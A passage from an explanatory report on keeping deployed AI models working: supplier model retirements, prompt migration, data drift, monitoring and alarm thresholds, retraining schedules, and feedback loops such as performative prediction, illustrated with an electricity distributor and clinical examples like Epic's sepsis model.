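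Notices can also go to the wrong person. Suppliers email the account that pays for the model, and Kim notes that this account sometimes belongs to a contractor. Several developers learned of a model's retirement only when their requests failed.

### Moving a prompt to a new model

Changing the model's name is usually easy. In software that only sends a model instructions, known as a *prompt*, the typical switch to another model in Kim's sample added six lines of code. Software built on a model that the customer had trained further needed nearly 700. Checking whether the new model does the job as well as the old one is harder, and only 4.5% of the developers' descriptions of their changes mentioned a set of tests for this.

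*AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in large companies, treats the prompt as a specification of the model's behaviour, which a new model may interpret differently. A single question may pass through five calls to a model: a safety check, working out what the user wants, rewriting the question, answering it and formatting the answer. The company has to check each call again when the model changes. Programmers have begun to complain in code comments about being tied to particular models. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) labels 11.2% of the debt it classified as "Model Dependency Debt".

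As with the receipt scanner, an average score can hide new mistakes. Xu and Wu asked three successive OpenAI models the same 900 test questions, 50 times each, changing only the model's name. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but on 8.3% of the questions the success rate fell by at least 20 points, too much for chance to explain. With the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but hardly changed under marking that allowed small formatting errors. An engineer reading a summary wouldn't care about a stray heading, but a program that files summaries automatically might reject it. Xu and Wu chose tests that these models still sometimes fail, so the changes would probably be smaller on routine work such as condensing fault reports.

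In a more encouraging case from industry, Verint, which makes customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint's staff compared 11 candidates. They dropped two that could not reliably produce the required output format and several others that were slower or not clearly more accurate than the old model. The models they chose did at least as well as the old one and answered faster. The old prompt also worked surprisingly well with other models, and neither rewriting it by hand nor using automatic tools clearly improved it.

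Verint ended up with two models in place of one, each with its own retirement date, because its main choice could not process files. The company has more than a dozen products that use language models, and it has been forced to change models roughly every 12 months. Only 51 of its test questions came from documents like its customers' own, so it could have missed small drops in performance.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to complete its first move to a new model, and that a structured set of tests cut this to a couple of weeks. An organization starting from scratch could therefore use up an entire 60-day notice period on one system.

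### AI inside other products

Some organizations rent a model without dealing with its developer. Make, for example, lets customers link their apps into automatic workflows. Make warned them in a notice, *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, that any workflow using either of two Claude models would fail after that date unless the customer selected another model.

Make's customers had chosen the model and could see its name, but the distributor bought its crew scheduler as a finished product. The supplier might add a rented language model in a routine update, perhaps to explain each day's schedule to the planners, and mention it in one line of the release notes. When the AI developer retires that model, it will notify the supplier, not the distributor. If the supplier doesn't replace the model in time, the planners will see a fault in their scheduling software with no obvious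 connection to AI. If it does, they may not notice the change, even if the new explanations are worse.

### Keeping track of who depends on what

Sculley and colleagues suggest access restrictions and strict service agreements to guard against undeclared consumers. If the purchasing analyst had needed permission to read the risk scores, the engineers would have known about her. But permission covers only the first reader. If she emails her spreadsheet to the budget office every month, the budget office becomes an undeclared consumer that doesn't appear in the access log. Strict controls can also discourage people from using the scores. An analyst who expects to wait three weeks for approval will probably go back to repeating last year's order. A short form that grants access at once and adds the user to a list would provide most of the benefit.

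A service agreement between the two teams could state what the score means and how much warning the engineers will give before changing it. This would have prevented the shortage, provided that the agreement covered the score's meaning as well as the hour at which the table updates. The distributor has less power over an AI developer. Under the notice terms above, the developer tells the distributor when a model will be retired but doesn't guarantee that the replacement will respond to the distributor's prompt the same way.

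A *model register* lists an organization's models with their owners, versions, inputs and known users. An *AI bill of materials* lists the components of a product, and could show the distributor that its scheduler contains a rented language model. Neither identifies users who haven't come forward, and the bill of materials wouldn't include the purchasing team anyway because it doesn't list users. Both also go out of date, sometimes without the organization changing anything. Every register that listed Gemini 3.7 Flash became wrong on the day Google redirected requests for it. Even New York's twice-yearly utility reports could miss a model that was introduced and withdrawn within eight weeks.

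Suppliers' bills and usage logs can help engineers find some unrecorded users. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by model and by API key, the code that identifies a customer's software. An engineer can use the export to find a forgotten program that still calls an old model, unless several programs share one key.

*Version pinning* means asking for one dated version of a model rather than the newest. It prevents an accidental change, but only until the supplier retires or redirects that version. Pinning can even cause the failure if nobody tracks the retirement date, although Kim found this in only 6 of 118 cases. Kim recommends an automatic check of model names against the suppliers' retirement lists. Whoever writes the check needs to read the suppliers' definitions carefully, because Microsoft uses "deprecated" in two ways. In its documentation, a deprecated model still works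 for existing customers, but in the data that its systems return to a program, the word means that the model is already gone, so a check that waits for it will raise the alarm too late. The distributor could pin a version indefinitely only by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, which would also make it responsible for the hardware and security.

Another precaution is a software layer that lets a company switch suppliers by changing one setting. Only 3% of the moves in Kim's sample came from projects that already had such a layer, and 70% of those were still late. The layer makes switching easier, but someone still has to know when to switch.

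Chishti and Oyinloye propose that customers write down what a model may and may not do, group their tests by type of risk, and block any update that fails. This suits a planned move to a new version. If the supplier changes the model in place, the customer cannot block the change, and the same tests can only reveal it afterwards. The distributor would have to run them every day, on old fault reports for which an engineer has written good summaries.

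None of these measures covers staff who use their own AI accounts. Suppose a field engineer finds the company's system clumsy, so she pastes rough notes into a chatbot on her own phone to tidy them, then copies the result into the fault report. The company has no contract, key or log for that chatbot, and the chatbot's supplier can change the model behind it overnight. If the chatbot starts leaving out corroded connectors, the company's own language model will summarise reports that never mentioned them, and the company's tests of that model will find nothing wrong. Blocking chatbots on company computers won't stop staff from using them on their phones. The company would probably learn more by asking its crews how they write their reports and promising not to punish anyone for the answer.

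## How models go out of date and how the decline is detected

A model can get worse even when nobody changes it, because the world it describes keeps changing. *Drift* is change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relationship between those data and what it predicts.

### What changes when a model drifts

Let *x* stand for a model's inputs and *y* for the quantity it predicts. For the distributor's demand forecaster, *x* includes the temperature, the hour and the day of the week, and *y* is the load on a substation. P(*x*) describes how often each combination of inputs occurs, and P(*y*|*x*) describes how likely each load is, given the inputs.

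In *covariate shift*, P(*x*) changes but P(*y*|*x*) doesn't. Suppose a summer has twelve days above 35°C, whereas the training data had only two. Customers run their air conditioners in such heat just as they did before, but the model forecasts electricity demand badly on those days because it was trained on so few like them. The old data are still correct, and the engineers just need data from more hot days.

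In *concept drift*, the relationship between inputs and outcome, P(*y*|*x*), changes. For example, when thousands of households replace their gas boilers with heat pumps, a freezing evening brings far more electricity demand than an equally cold evening did three years earlier. The old data are now misleading, but a check on the inputs would not detect the problem because the weather is still normal.

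*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate statistical test for each of two kinds of drift, but real infrastructure networks often have both at once. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues, 2026) notes that buildings join and leave a district heating network, change occupants and are renovated, and that the heat supplier may not know.

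A model's scores can become less accurate while its ranking stays correct. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. At a hospital where 20% do, it may underestimate the risks but still rank the patients correctly. They also cite a study of seven models for predicting kidney injury, whose rankings stayed accurate for nine years while their probabilities became less accurate. At the distributor, this would cause errors in the purchasing team's spreadsheet, which uses the scores themselves, but not in the crew scheduler, which needs only the ranking.

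Sometimes a model seems to have gone out of date only because a change in the surrounding IT has altered the meaning of a field. Suppose a new metering system stores each hour's average load in the column where the old system stored the hour's peak. The forecasts suddenly look too high, as they would if demand had fallen. If the engineers retrain the model on the new records, its test scores recover, but it now forecasts averages, which are too low for a control room that needs peaks. The engineers should correct the column instead, because the original model still forecasts peaks correctly.

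### How quickly models decline

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of how models age, in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They applied four standard kinds of model to 32 data sets on weather, flight delays, share prices and hospital waiting times. For each of the 128 pairs of model and data set, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year before a random date, tested it on data from a random later date, and divided the new error by the error at launch. Models got worse with age in 91% of the pairs.

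The result is more worrying because Vela and colleagues had chosen data without abrupt changes. But the figure of 91% doesn't show how much worse the models became, which varied a lot. Some models stayed accurate for years although their data had visibly drifted. On one data set, a neural network worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, while a linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew. Vela and colleagues conclude that drift in the data is not enough to explain why a model fails or to determine when it needs retraining.

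Two later studies of working infrastructure found milder decline. The bank ING uses models to forecast how much processor time and memory its servers will need over the next two weeks. In *Prepared for the Unknown*, Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025) ran such models on about nine months of data without updating them. Errors stayed fairly steady for most of the 16 series, though they rose slowly for memory use on five of the eight machines. On one machine, the error in forecasting processor use rose sharply, then fell again on its own because the server's workload returned to its old pattern. Spoek and colleagues trained eight kinds of model on 2020 data from Munich's heating network and did not update them afterwards. The average error rose from 20.0% of the mean load in 2021 to 22.9% in 2023, then fell to 20.7% in 2024.

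### A monitoring cycle

Before the forecaster goes into service, the engineers measure its error on data it was not trained on, both overall and separately for important cases such as storm days. They record these figures as a baseline for monitoring, because without them nobody could tell later whether the model had become less accurate or had performed poorly from the start.

Every night, a program compares the latest inputs with those from a reference period. It raises an alarm when, in the notation of Guan and colleagues, δ(P_ref, P_cur) > ε, where δ is the difference between the two sets of data and ε is a limit chosen in advance. The reference period should come from the same season, or the program will raise an alarm every winter. The program also checks for missing or impossible values.

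The program monitors the model's outputs in the same way. If the fault-risk model usually gives 3% of transformers a high score and this week gives 9%, something has changed, but it may be the condition of the transformers rather than the accuracy of the model. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds signals from the people and systems around a model, such as clusters of cases in which staff overrode it, IT support tickets and recent software updates.

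Substations record their actual load, so the engineers can score each forecast a day later. A small bias is easy to miss from day to day, so several of the studies that *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reviews use a cumulative-sum chart. Suppose the forecaster's average daily error is typically 3 MW in either direction. Each day, a program takes the amount by which the forecast was too low, subtracts an allowance of 1 MW, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. While the forecasts are unbiased, the total usually stays well below 20 MW. If they start to run 3 MW low on average, the total grows by about 2 MW a day and reaches 20 MW after about ten days, even though no single day looks unusual.

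The company also has to decide how much decline it will accept. Dolin and colleagues define an unacceptable decline as *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ, where *M*₀ is the model's performance at launch, *M*₁ is its performance now and τ is the largest acceptable fall. This limit matters because a company with millions of meter readings can detect declines too small to affect anybody.

Finally, the alarm has to reach a named person who knows what to do and has the authority to do it. For example, if the forecaster's error stays above the limit for a week, the engineer on duty tells the control room, checks the data feeds and decides whether to restore the previous version. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some health organizations give each model three owners: a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional. Together they have the necessary skills, but they still have to agree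 on who acts first.

Many organizations do much less than this. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports that most of the institutions interviewed monitored their models ad hoc. A chief medical informatics officer at a large academic medical centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was a yearly check. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release.

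### When the true outcome comes late or never

The demand forecaster is easy to monitor because actual demand is known the next day. The fault-risk model is much harder to monitor. A transformer that it rates as sound may take years to fail, and crews mostly inspect equipment with high risk scores, so the company learns little about the rest. Without outcomes, the engineers can detect covariate shift but cannot directly detect concept drift.

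Some arithmetic shows how much checking this takes. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly faulty equipment that the model flags. Suppose the fault-risk model's sensitivity was 85% at launch and the company wants to know if it has fallen to 80%. The engineers choose a one-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 if nothing has changed. They also want 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real fall to 80% four times out of five. The number of faulty items they need is approximately

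*n* = [1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20)]² / (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 342.

If 2% of the equipment is faulty, finding 342 faults means fully checking about 17,100 items, including those that the model rated as safe. Crews that can do 100 extra inspections a week would need more than three years, and the model might have changed several times by then. So many inspections are needed because the fall in sensitivity is small. Among 1,000 items, 20 are faulty, and the model flags 17 of them at the old sensitivity and 16 at the new one. Detecting a larger fall, from 85% to 65%, would take only about 25 faults by the same formula, or 1,250 inspections.

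Checking only the flagged equipment would be cheaper, but it would only measure how many of the model's warnings are right. A model could flag fewer and fewer faulty transformers while nearly all of its warnings remained correct.

Substitutes for the true outcome can help detect a model's decline. According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), hospitals mostly monitor AI in radiology by reviewing small, hand-labelled samples. The brief describes a tool that compares a commercial model for spotting brain bleeds with five other models and warns the radiologist when they disagree. The tool doesn't need access to the commercial model's internals, so it would also suit a utility that has bought its software. But agreement is weak evidence of accuracy after concept drift, because six forecasting models trained before the heat pumps arrived may all produce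 similar forecasts that are too low.

The language model that condenses fault reports can't be checked against a single correct summary, so the company could have a second language model, called an AI judge, grade its summaries. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the judge can change too. If the grades fall, the cause may be worse summaries, a new template for the reports or an update to the judge. To see whether the judge's standards have changed, the company can have it regrade a fixed set of summaries that engineers have already marked. This won't show how well the judge grades summaries of this month's faults, so engineers still have to read some new summaries. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring each ability, such as summarizing, across all the tasks that use it. This avoids duplicated work, but according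 to the paper the monitoring would still be expensive, particularly for institutions with little IT infrastructure.

### Too many alarms

An organization with many models may also get too many false alarms. Suppose a hospital group runs 50 models and makes ten checks on each every week. If each check has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the group can expect 50 × 10 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms a week, or about 260 a year. If one model fails and triggers one alarm, that alarm will arrive alongside an average of five false ones that week. After months of investigating false alarms, staff may start to close alarms without looking at them.

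Making each check stricter reduces false alarms, but more evidence is then needed to detect the same decline. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the group would get one false alarm every 20 weeks. In the fault-risk example, a test that strict would need about 1,100 faulty items instead of 342, and finding them would take about 55,000 inspections.

Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which is closer to what the staff care about. The staff could also drop some of the checks. Ten checks on one model often respond to the same events, and a change in an input that the model barely uses is rarely worth investigating.

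### The Epic Sepsis Model

One of the best known failures in medical AI went undetected because there was no good baseline. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an electronic health records supplier, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis above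 a random patient without it, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported a much higher AUC.

Wong and colleagues did not follow the model over time, so their result is not evidence of drift. The gap came at least partly from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when a patient has sepsis. The setting mattered too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside tests of the same model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

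Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. Even with settings chosen for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The results exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, in which patients met the criteria within their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using scores that early.

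These data come from the period just after each launch, so they give the four health systems a good baseline but don't show how the new version will perform over time. In August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the old version, though the Michigan results had been public for about four years and a replacement had existed for nearly three. Some of these hospitals may have tested the old version and found that it worked well enough for them, but a lack of evidence no longer explained why the others kept using it.

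### Stanford Health Care's framework

Stanford Health Care, the hospital system linked to Stanford University, has a monitoring framework that starts from the actions staff must take when a model misbehaves. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, divide the work into three parts:

- **System integrity** covers whether the system is running, whether it produces errors, and whether changes in the surrounding IT have had unintended effects.
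- **Performance** covers whether the model remains accurate as medical practice, and therefore its data, changes.
- **Impact** covers whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients.

Each plan specifies what to measure, when to review the measurements, who is responsible for acting, and what action to take. The framework applies to both traditional models and generative AI.

The division is useful because a system can pass one part and fail another. At the distributor, a check on system integrity might catch the new metering system's change from peaks to averages, which someone checking performance alone would probably mistake for drift. The fault-risk model might rank equipment as well as ever but have no impact because the planners have stopped using its list. Better retraining would not help, and the company might retire the model.

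Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring takes effort and money that health systems with limited resources may not have. They also found it hard to fit monitoring into a complex organization whose departments have conflicting priorities and define success differently. The distributor's departments could disagree in the same way. Finance may want fewer call-outs while the control room wants fewer surprises. A forecaster can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other, so someone has to decide which measure counts before an alarm goes off.

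### Retraining too often or too rarely

Teams usually retrain a model when it has declined, and many retrain on a schedule without waiting for a decline. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of keeping an outdated model. Four hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour, plus an allowance for the risk that the new version is worse, might come to about $1,000. If an outdated model costs $500 a day in bad forecasts, retraining pays off when the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days.

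Losses usually build up more gradually. Suppose they start at zero after each retraining and grow by $5 a day. If the company retrains every *T* days, its average daily cost is 1,000/*T* for retraining plus 2.5*T* for bad forecasts. Retraining every week costs about $160 a day, mostly in engineers' time, and retraining every 90 days costs about $236, mostly in bad forecasts. The cheapest interval is √(2 × 1,000/5) = 20 days, at $100 a day. Any interval from two weeks to a month costs within 10% of that, so rough estimates are good enough.

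In practice, nobody knows in advance how fast a model will decline. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) look for the retraining schedule that minimizes the total cost of retraining and errors. They criticize the common practice of retraining whenever a drift detector raises an alarm. Drift detectors don't factor in the cost of retraining, so they trigger it far too often when it is expensive. Their proposed method forecasts how well the current model and a retrained one would each perform, and it beat the existing methods on seven data sets.

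A detector can save work compared with retraining on a frequent fixed schedule. At ING, Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues compared monthly retraining with retraining only after a detector had found a change. The detector cut the number of retrainings by 50% to 67%. Compared with monthly retraining, accuracy improved for seven of the 16 series, stayed the same for one and fell for eight. Most of the falls were small, but the error for memory use on one machine was 19.2% higher. That machine's workload changed suddenly and often, and after each alarm the detector needed a period of inactivity to collect new reference data, so it probably missed the next change. They suggest a fixed schedule for machines like that one. After an alarm, they waited until the end of the week to retrain, because a data scientist had to be available to check the new model before it went into service.

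In Munich, retraining after alarms reduced the average error by 4.4% in 2021 and by 18.4% in 2024, compared with the frozen models. The frozen models were only slightly worse in 2024 than in 2021, so most of the increase in benefit came from the retrained models improving, perhaps because they had more data to learn from. The benefit was not consistently related to the number of alarms in a year. The error of one type of model fell from 30.0% to 19.3% over the four years, while two of the eight got worse. Retraining the whole set took about three minutes of computing, so the main expense for a company of this kind is probably the checking.

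Some newer forecasting models need no retraining on local data. Spoek and colleagues tested two that take in the last 12 weeks of heat demand each time they make a forecast, and both beat all the conventional models, retrained or not. An operator who uses them does not have to decide whether to retrain, but still needs the monitoring. If a meter starts to record the wrong quantity, the bad data can affect the next day's forecast, and there is no retraining step at which an engineer might notice the error.

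Another way to reduce the work is to train one model on many time series. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports that such models stay accurate with less frequent retraining, which can cut computing costs by up to 75%. Their forecasts also change less from one version to the next, which helps planners who have already booked crews.

Besides affecting other components, retraining can cause what Guan and colleagues describe as *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model that learns from new data loses what it had learned from old data. A forecasting model updated on three mild winters may do worse in the next severe one. Vela and colleagues noted in 2022 that healthcare and other high-risk industries had preferred to avoid automatic retraining for reasons like this. Without it, a person has to approve each new version, which takes staff time.

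### Why compliance records may not show whether a system works

The records that regulators already collect about AI systems in service are often a poor substitute for monitoring. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to explain why. Companies that test such cars in California have had to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving or a person took over. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will probably report fewer disengagements per mile than one that tests the same software in a busy city centre. California has since changed its reporting rules, which makes it harder to compare one year with another.

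The crash reports that companies send to the US road safety regulator don't include the miles driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are safer. Some crashes appear more than once, and some companies have better access to information about crashes than others. Lin and colleagues consider these reports valuable for spotting incidents, which is their purpose. But a fair comparison needs a count of how often something could have gone wrong, and usually only the operator has it. For example, a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver could compare their crash rates with those of human drivers because it had Waymo's mileage, though Waymo has an interest in the result.

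The same problem could arise if New York's regulators used the utilities' twice-yearly filings to judge how well their AI works. Suppose one utility reports 12 faults that its model missed and another reports three. The first may have a worse model, or more or older equipment. It may also be the only one that inspects transformers its model has rated as safe. A utility that never does this will find few missed faults until the equipment fails, and even then it may attribute the failure to the weather. The regulators would learn more by asking each utility how many items rated as safe it had inspected, how it chose them and how many turned out to be faulty.

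## How models alter the data they are later trained on

Drift can come from outside or from the AI component itself, which can change the data that engineers later train it on. Sculley and colleagues note that these feedback loops make it hard to predict a model's behavior before release. Slow loops are harder to notice, for example when engineers retrain the model only once a year.

### Direct and hidden loops

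In a *direct* feedback loop, a model influences which data it is later trained on. The distributor's fault-risk model determines which equipment the crews inspect, the crews record what they find, and engineers retrain the model on those records.

In a *hidden* loop, two systems affect each other through the world. Sculley and colleagues imagine a web page on which one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. Improving one system changes what visitors click on, which changes the data the other is later trained on. The two systems can belong to different companies, such as investment firms whose models respond to each other's trades.

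Suppose a car-charging company uses its own model to find the hours when electricity demand is low, and charges its customers' cars then. Demand in those hours rises, and the electricity distributor's forecasting model learns the new pattern when it is next retrained. By then the charging company's model has moved the cars to other hours, so the forecast is wrong again. Each company sees drift, and neither has records that would explain it. Undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge, can create the same kind of loop inside one company.

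### Transformers that look safe because crews inspect them

Suppose 1,000 of the distributor's transformers each have a 40% chance of failing within a year if nobody inspects or repairs them. The company inspects every transformer with a predicted risk of at least 30%, and inspection and repair halve the risk to 20%. The model correctly predicts 40%, crews inspect all 1,000, and 200 fail instead of 400.

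The engineers then retrain the model on that year's records. Since 200 of the 1,000 transformers failed, the new model predicts a risk of 20%. This is below the threshold, so inspections stop and 400 transformers fail. The next retraining brings the prediction back to 40%, and inspections resume. If the engineers train on all past years instead of the latest one, the average failure rate hovers around 30%, and the company still inspects roughly every other year.

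Testing the new model before release wouldn't reveal this. Predicted probabilities are commonly scored by their average squared error, with a failure counted as 1 and a survival as 0, so lower scores are better. On the latest year's records, the old model scores 0.20 and the new one 0.16, so the new one passes. In service it scores 0.28 because failures have doubled. The test data came from a year when the old model was triggering inspections that the new model doesn't trigger.

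Monitoring can make the problem worse by prompting retraining. The old model predicted twice the observed failure rate, which would set off an alarm, and the obvious response is to retrain the model, which stops the inspections. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same apparent error in medicine. A model predicts that a patient with sepsis will develop low blood pressure within six hours, clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure does not drop. In a later evaluation, the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Lenert and colleagues (2019) concluded that the better a model and the treatments it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

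According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can remain accurate after release while its use harms patients, and a decline in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that the model is helping patients. An organization therefore can't interpret a model's accuracy without knowing how staff responded to its predictions.

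### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described such loops mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from one fixed distribution. Here they come from D(*θ*), the distribution that results when the model with parameters *θ* is in use. If ℓ(*Z*; *θ*) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case *Z*, its *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that its own use produces:

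PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from D(*θ*).

Each round of repeated retraining instead chooses the next parameters, *θ*ₜ₊₁, to minimize the average loss on data from D(*θ*ₜ), which the previous model helped to produce. A *stable point* is a model that would not change if it were retrained on the data it helped to produce.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The three quantities are:

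- **ε (sensitivity)** limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by a given amount.
- **γ (strong convexity)** is the minimum curvature of the loss. A sharply curved loss has a well-defined best model, so a small change in the data can't move it far.
- **β (smoothness)** limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the model's influence on the data is weak enough compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each retraining multiplies the distance from that point by at most εβ/γ.

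Suppose the distributor stops using a threshold and instead gives transformers more attention the higher their predicted risk, so that each predicted percentage point lowers the real risk by half a point. Starting from a prediction of 40%, successive retrainings produce predictions of 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, which eventually settle at about 26.7%. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the convergence condition is ε < 1, which is met here because ε is 0.5. If each predicted point lowered the real risk by a full point, ε would be 1 and the prediction would alternate between 40% and zero indefinitely.

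At the stable point, 26.7% of the transformers fail, as the model predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable model as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". But a manager who wants to cut the maintenance budget needs to know that the risk of failure without attention is 40%, which the model's accurate prediction doesn't show.

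The model with the lowest performative risk may still not give a useful number. Under the original 30% threshold, predicting exactly 30% gives the lowest squared error in service. That prediction is just high enough to trigger an inspection, but it is neither the risk with inspection nor the risk without it.

Real systems break several of the assumptions behind the guarantee. Thresholds are the most obvious problem, because moving a prediction from 30.1% to 29.9% doubles the transformers' failure rate, and no finite ε can describe that jump. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, where the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 and there is no stable point. They also assume that the same model always produces the same data, but storms, budgets and planners' trust in the model vary from year to year. Without strong convexity, which neural networks generally lack, retraining can fail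 to converge no matter how small ε is. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) tries to extend the theory by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

Retraining may still work when an assumption is broken, but the guarantee no longer applies. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies models that strongly influence their data, assuming that part of what they predict, such as an item's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model. It finds that regularization, which engineers normally use to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, also helps to control this influence. Few organizations could measure ε, so the condition is more useful for explaining why retraining goes wrong than for predicting whether it will.

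### Finding problems only where people look

The transformer loop arises because staff prevent the predicted outcome. A different loop arises when staff learn only about the places the model sends them to. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this loop using an urn with red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the only police officer goes, and the ball goes back in the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

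If the two areas have equal crime rates, the officer's time can end up divided in almost any proportion, depending on the starting balls and on luck. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of visits that go to B eventually approaches 100%, because an area that the officer rarely visits adds little to the data.

Ensign and colleagues then simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using police records and estimates of drug use. Dividing the police in proportion to estimated drug crime would send 56.7% of them to the first area, but the urn model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

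Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how likely the police were to be in the area. If officers go to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, the system drops 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those in B. With this change, both the urn and a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, came close to the right division. The correction depends on officers' discoveries and residents' reports reflecting true crime rates. They acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed, in which case the correction might not work.

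The distributor's fault-risk model could create either kind of loop, depending on what its engineers count as a fault. If they train it on defects that crews discover, frequently inspected equipment will look riskier and be inspected even more. Training it on failures instead will make the same equipment look safer, so it will lose its inspections.

### Simulations of clinical models

Self-fulfilling loops can also occur in hospitals. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. If doctors believe the prediction and give palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die, and the record will then make the prediction look correct. The researchers simulated this with data from about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, changing survivors to deaths whenever the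 model wrongly predicted death and the simulated clinician trusted it.

In a study they call a worst-case analysis, Adam and colleagues found that when clinicians always trusted the model, the share of survivors whom it wrongly flagged kept growing with each update. In one test the AUC stayed stable throughout, because the ranking of patients hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only this score would have missed the problem. A model updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated, but only when there was no feedback from the model's predictions into its later training data. With feedback, the old model did better. Retraining only on the past year's data was among the worst options, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new records system. The decline was slower when clinicians were more sceptical of the model.

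Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, ran a larger simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They mostly examined the opposite effect, in which a correct warning prevents the outcome. They set each model to catch 90% of cases and measured its specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag.

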